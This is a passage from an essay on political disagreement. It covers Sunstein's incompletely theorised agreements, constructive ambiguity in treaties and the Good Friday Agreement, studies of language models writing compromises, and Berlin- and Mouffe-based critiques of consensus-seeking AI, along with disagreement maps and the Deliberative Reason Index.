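Rawls hoped that people who disagree about particular cases could agree on principles. Sunstein was more interested in how people who disagree on principles could agree on particular cases, because people often accept the same principle but disagree about what it requires. He gives the example of Americans who favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. People can likewise agree on the 27 ideals of We the People and disagree about how to apply them. A mediator seeking a settlement may therefore do better to ask opponents about specific measures than about their reasons.

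Sunstein also thought that narrow agreements are kinder to the people who lose. If judges decide a case without ruling on anyone's deepest beliefs, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". He mentioned judges who wanted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, for different reasons. Opponents of abortion lost that argument in 1992 but kept their standing in American law and their chance to win later. The agreement to keep *Roe* depended on who sat on the court, and in 2022 a Supreme Court with different members overruled it.

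Unshared reasons also cause trouble when a new case comes up. The legislators who protected the rare plant will disagree about protecting a beetle that has no medical use. Someone who knew their reasons could have predicted the disagreement, so translation is still useful even when people can reach a settlement without it.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Negotiators who can't agree on a point sometimes choose words that each side can read in its own way. This is called constructive ambiguity, a term that *Still agreeing to disagree* traces to Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state.

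Ambiguity lets the parties start on what they have agreed without waiting for the rest. It can also help them at home. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* examines the water annex to the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, where some vague passages let each government present the treaty differently to its own public, which reduced opposition. Legislators use vague words to leave decisions to officials who took no part in the bargain. Sunstein's examples are laws that require regulation to be "feasible" or to leave "a margin of safety", terms that the officials must then interpret.

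When opponents agree on an ambiguous text, their dispute tends to return when someone applies it. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations to disarm. Byers (2004, *Agreeing to Disagree*) writes that people at first celebrated the resolution as a sign of new unity, and he treats its ambiguity as intentional. Four months later the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming authority under existing resolutions, while France and Russia insisted that the Council had never authorised force.

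The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. Unionists wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists wanted a united Ireland. According to Whitten's *The Belfast 'Good Friday' Agreement and Unconstructive Ambiguity* (2020), the text let them agree on means without resolving their dispute about ends. In referendums, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland and 94% in the Republic approved the agreement.

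The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to achieve the disarmament of paramilitary groups within two years. Sinn Féin, the republican party linked to the IRA, took this as a promise to try. Many unionists thought disarmament had to come before Sinn Féin could join a government. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* records that the Ulster Unionist Party leader, David Trimble, refused to form the power-sharing government after the 1998 elections, and it did not take office until December 1999. *Cooking the Fudge* (2009), a study of the years up to 2007, concludes that the ambiguity helped political progress but not relations between the two communities.

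Whitten also points to an ambiguity that nobody seems to have wanted. Ministers laid two versions of the agreement before Parliament, one giving priority to the deal between the parties and the other to the treaty between Britain and Ireland. British law defines the agreement by the first version, while Britain's withdrawal agreement with the European Union follows the second. The deal between the parties may be unenforceable in court, but the treaty is binding. In 2020 the British government and the European Commission took opposite sides over a trade bill, and both claimed to be defending the Good Friday Agreement.

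A model's vague wording usually resembles this second kind of ambiguity. When a model drafts "Everyone deserves dignity and compassion at the end of life" because the sentence is likely to win approval, nobody has decided to leave the meaning of "dignity" open, and participants may not know that others read it differently. The political analyst Mikhail Troitskiy writes in RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018) that ambiguity can serve the common good if all sides consent to it, which is a useful standard here.

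A mediator could apply this standard by printing both readings of a vague sentence beside it, with a case where they conflict. If the parties still want the sentence, they have chosen to leave it vague. They should also have something worth doing in the meantime and a way to settle the question later. The Northern Irish parties had a ceasefire to protect and institutions to set up, but a group that endorses a sentence about dignity may have nothing to do next.

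This standard is harder to meet when the public is involved. Explaining both readings of the water treaty to Israelis and Jordanians might have revived the opposition that the vague wording had calmed. Only the two governments could consent to the ambiguity, because it was designed to escape their citizens' notice. A platform with thousands of participants has no negotiators who know about the ambiguity, so leaving it unexplained misleads everyone.

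### Compromises written by a model

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, published in April 2026, tested whether a language model could write compromises. The researchers used 2,400 pairs of short accounts of public places such as parks, churches and neighbourhoods. In half the pairs, one writer felt safe and the other less safe. In the rest, one felt welcome and the other excluded. Each writer also suggested improvements. The writers in each pair had never met, and they usually described different places of the same type.

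Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, wrote compromises in four ways. The simplest used a single request. The second asked the model to list each side's suggestions, find similarities and build on them. The third also had the model score and revise its own work. The fourth took its scores from a separate model, trained on 3,000 pairs of stories to estimate how similar two texts are in the feelings and experiences they express.

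The aim was "empathic neutrality", meaning that a compromise should be equally close to both accounts. If *s*_A and *s*_B are its similarity scores with the two views, the method tries to make

|*s*_A − *s*_B|

as small as possible. A compromise that scores 0.2 with both sides is perfectly neutral by this measure, and one that scores 0.7 and 0.8 is not, though both sides would probably prefer the second. The instructions also asked for higher scores, but the researchers chose the final candidates by the gap alone. They acknowledge that future work should take account of how much empathy each side has for the compromise. Stray and colleagues' rule for neutral answers avoids the problem by considering only answers on the Pareto frontier, which would exclude the compromise that scores 0.2.

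Fifty people in the United States then rated compromises from 1 to 100. Each took the role of either the satisfied or the dissatisfied writer and judged five pairs. For each pair, they saw one compromise from the single request, one from the step-by-step method, two from the method with outside scores, and the opponent's own suggestion. The two compromises written with outside scores came first 40% and 37% of the time, compared with 18% for the step-by-step version, 5% for the single request and 0% for the opponent's suggestion.

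The outside scores clearly helped, but the raters had no stake in the places and were guessing what someone else would accept. In one published example, the preferred method also produced longer texts with more measures, which may be what raters liked.

Most of the disputes were about how people use places. One writer liked an open park with a sense of community, while another was uneasy about dogs off the lead. A fenced area for dogs gives both of them much of what they want. They don't disagree about whether dogs matter more than children, but the fence would work even if they did.

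Two writers had a deeper dispute over a church. One felt loved there and would change nothing about its practices. If people felt excluded, this writer would find out why and "give them the gospel". The other, who was raised Catholic and felt excluded as an LGBTQ+ person, wanted the church to accept everyone without exception. The suggestions from the method with outside scores were mediated sessions, a liaison committee, regular dialogue and a scheme pairing newcomers with existing members. Both writers might welcome some of these, but none settles whether the church would marry two men. They give people ways to discuss the disagreement, which may be the best available answer but is not a compromise.

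In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) treat compromise more literally, as a point between two positions. GPT-3.5 writes ten sentences that combine the positions of two coalitions. Software then represents the meanings of sentences as numbers and picks the sentence closest to the average of the two positions, weighted by coalition size. If 30 people meet 10, the target lies a quarter of the way from the larger group's position to the smaller group's. In simulations about global warming, coalitions reached a majority after about five rounds, compared with 42 when the mediator proposed random sentences.

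The participants in these simulations were also software, and they generally accepted any sentence that was closer to their ideal than the status quo was. The researchers note that this link between distance and preference may not always hold. It fails badly for prohibitions. "The graves may be moved" and "The graves may not be moved" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, and the families would not see moving half of the graves as a compromise.

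### The case against seeking agreement

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some good things conflict by their nature, such as liberty and equality or justice and mercy. The waiting period in the assisted dying bill is a small example, because even a perfectly wise parliament would have to trade off protecting people from pressure against relieving suffering.

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, a 2026 essay in Noema magazine, Wichers uses Berlin's ideas to argue against systems that search for consensus. Wichers reasons that if values conflict permanently, democracy can only manage the conflict, and its merit is that it "institutionalizes losing". A defeated party keeps its seats, its right to criticise and its chance to win next time. An AI system "must optimize for something", and whoever chooses the objective has already favoured some values over others. People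 who lose out under an algorithm have no standing to challenge it. Wichers thinks better training can't solve this.

But Berlin's pluralism leaves room for compromise. In a passage Wichers quotes, he described the work of politics as preserving "an uneasy equilibrium" between conflicting values, and that equilibrium presumably consists largely of compromises. His view gives reason to doubt that a compromise ends the conflict. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly draws on Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls to argue that conflicts of value should stay visible while people deliberate.

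The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to consensus for a different reason. According to *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), she distinguishes antagonism, in which people treat opponents as enemies with no legitimate place in politics, from agonism, in which they fight opponents but accept their right to take part. Agonistic politics can be angry and passionate. The Boston abortion leaders came close to this ideal because they warned each other of threats even as they became firmer opponents, though they were quieter than Mouffe requires.

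Mouffe's adversaries still need some agreement, since they compete within a shared democratic framework. This is close to Rawls's overlapping consensus, though Rawls wanted agreement on a fuller account of justice.

### Maps of disagreement

The premise that an AI system must optimise for something is nearly true, but the objective need not be agreement. The software behind a Polis map looks for the directions in which people's votes differ most, and it can do this as well with two hostile camps as with one contented group. Wichers accepts that AI can map lines of conflict "without choosing a side", and approves of a chatbot used by Team Mirai, a new Japanese party. The chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The party then decided what to do with the suggestions and answered for its choices at an election. These exceptions are hard to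 reconcile with the claim that the problem is inherent in AI.

Maps can still favour some people. Someone chooses the questions and how many clusters to show, and five families who object to moving graves may be lumped in with a larger group that dislikes the road. Wichers is right that publishing the code doesn't give those families a say. They would need a procedure that, for example, gives them the right to see the map before the council does and to have their objection added. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) calls this kind of protection contestability, and prefers structured dispute to consensus where power is unequal.

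Developers can also measure success without rewarding agreement. The Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies, measures what they call meta-consensus: a shared understanding of how reasons lead to policies, whether or not people agree on either. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of people, *c* is the correlation between their ratings and *p* the correlation between their rankings. The index is

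DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs).

Two people who disagree about the considerations (*c* = −0.6) and nearly as much about policy (*p* = −0.5) score 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. Two others who largely agree on policy (*p* = 0.9) but share few of the reasons (*c* = 0.2) score 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4. The index therefore doesn't penalise opponents for staying opposed, but it gives low scores to incompletely theorised agreements, which Sunstein considers one of the best ways for divided people to live together. Wichers has a point, because even a measure that is neutral about agreement favours one idea of good politics over another.

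In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) used the index to test groups of five AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models were about as polite and thorough in their arguments as people are. But with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The largest gain came on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and the index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The models also started with about a third of the diversity of views found among people. In a small pilot, personas based on real participants raised the diversity above the human level, but the index did not improve.

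These results come from models arguing with one another. They are a good reason not to replace citizens with models, but they don't show how accurately a model can map a disagreement between people. Flechtner suggests using the index on the Habermas Machine to find out whether its participants reason their way to common ground or only accept a convenient wording.

### Reasons for the people who lose

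In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who defend deliberative democracy, argue that giving reasons is more important because moral disagreement will last. A law binds the people who voted against it, so those who passed it owe them a justification they could recognise as fair, even if it doesn't persuade them. Gutmann and Thompson also ask each side to choose reasons that reject as little as possible of what its opponents believe. Rawls likewise wrote that political justification is "addressed to others who disagree with us".

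Philosophers disagree about what counts as such a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes consensus theorists, who require reasons that everyone shares or can at least assess, from convergence theorists, who allow each person a different reason. On the convergence view, the law that protects the rare plant may be justified to every legislator who voted for it. Neither view offers much to a family that sees no reason to accept a road through its relatives' graves.

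The council still has to tell that family something. "We have taken heritage concerns into account" would add an insult to the loss. A more honest letter might read:

> You told us that nobody may move the dead for the sake of traffic. We have decided to move them. The other route would have taken lorries past a school, and we judged that danger worse. We know this does not answer your objection.

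Councillors have to know what the families believe, and how firmly, to write this letter. They could have approved the road without knowing this, but they couldn't have justified the decision to the people who lost. A model could draft the letter, and the families could check whether it describes their objection correctly, but the councillors would have to endorse the reasons it gives.

Mouffe's supporters may reply that reasons are a poor substitute for power, and that the families need a chance to overturn the decision. In most disputes, the losing side can have both reasons and that chance. After losing the vote on assisted dying, Lauren Edwards could promise that others would take up the cause again. But a later council can't put the graves back as they were, just as a later parliament can't undo an assisted death or spare someone suffering they have already endured. When a decision can't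 be reversed, the chance to win next time is worth much less to the people who lost, so they have a stronger claim to a full hearing before the vote.
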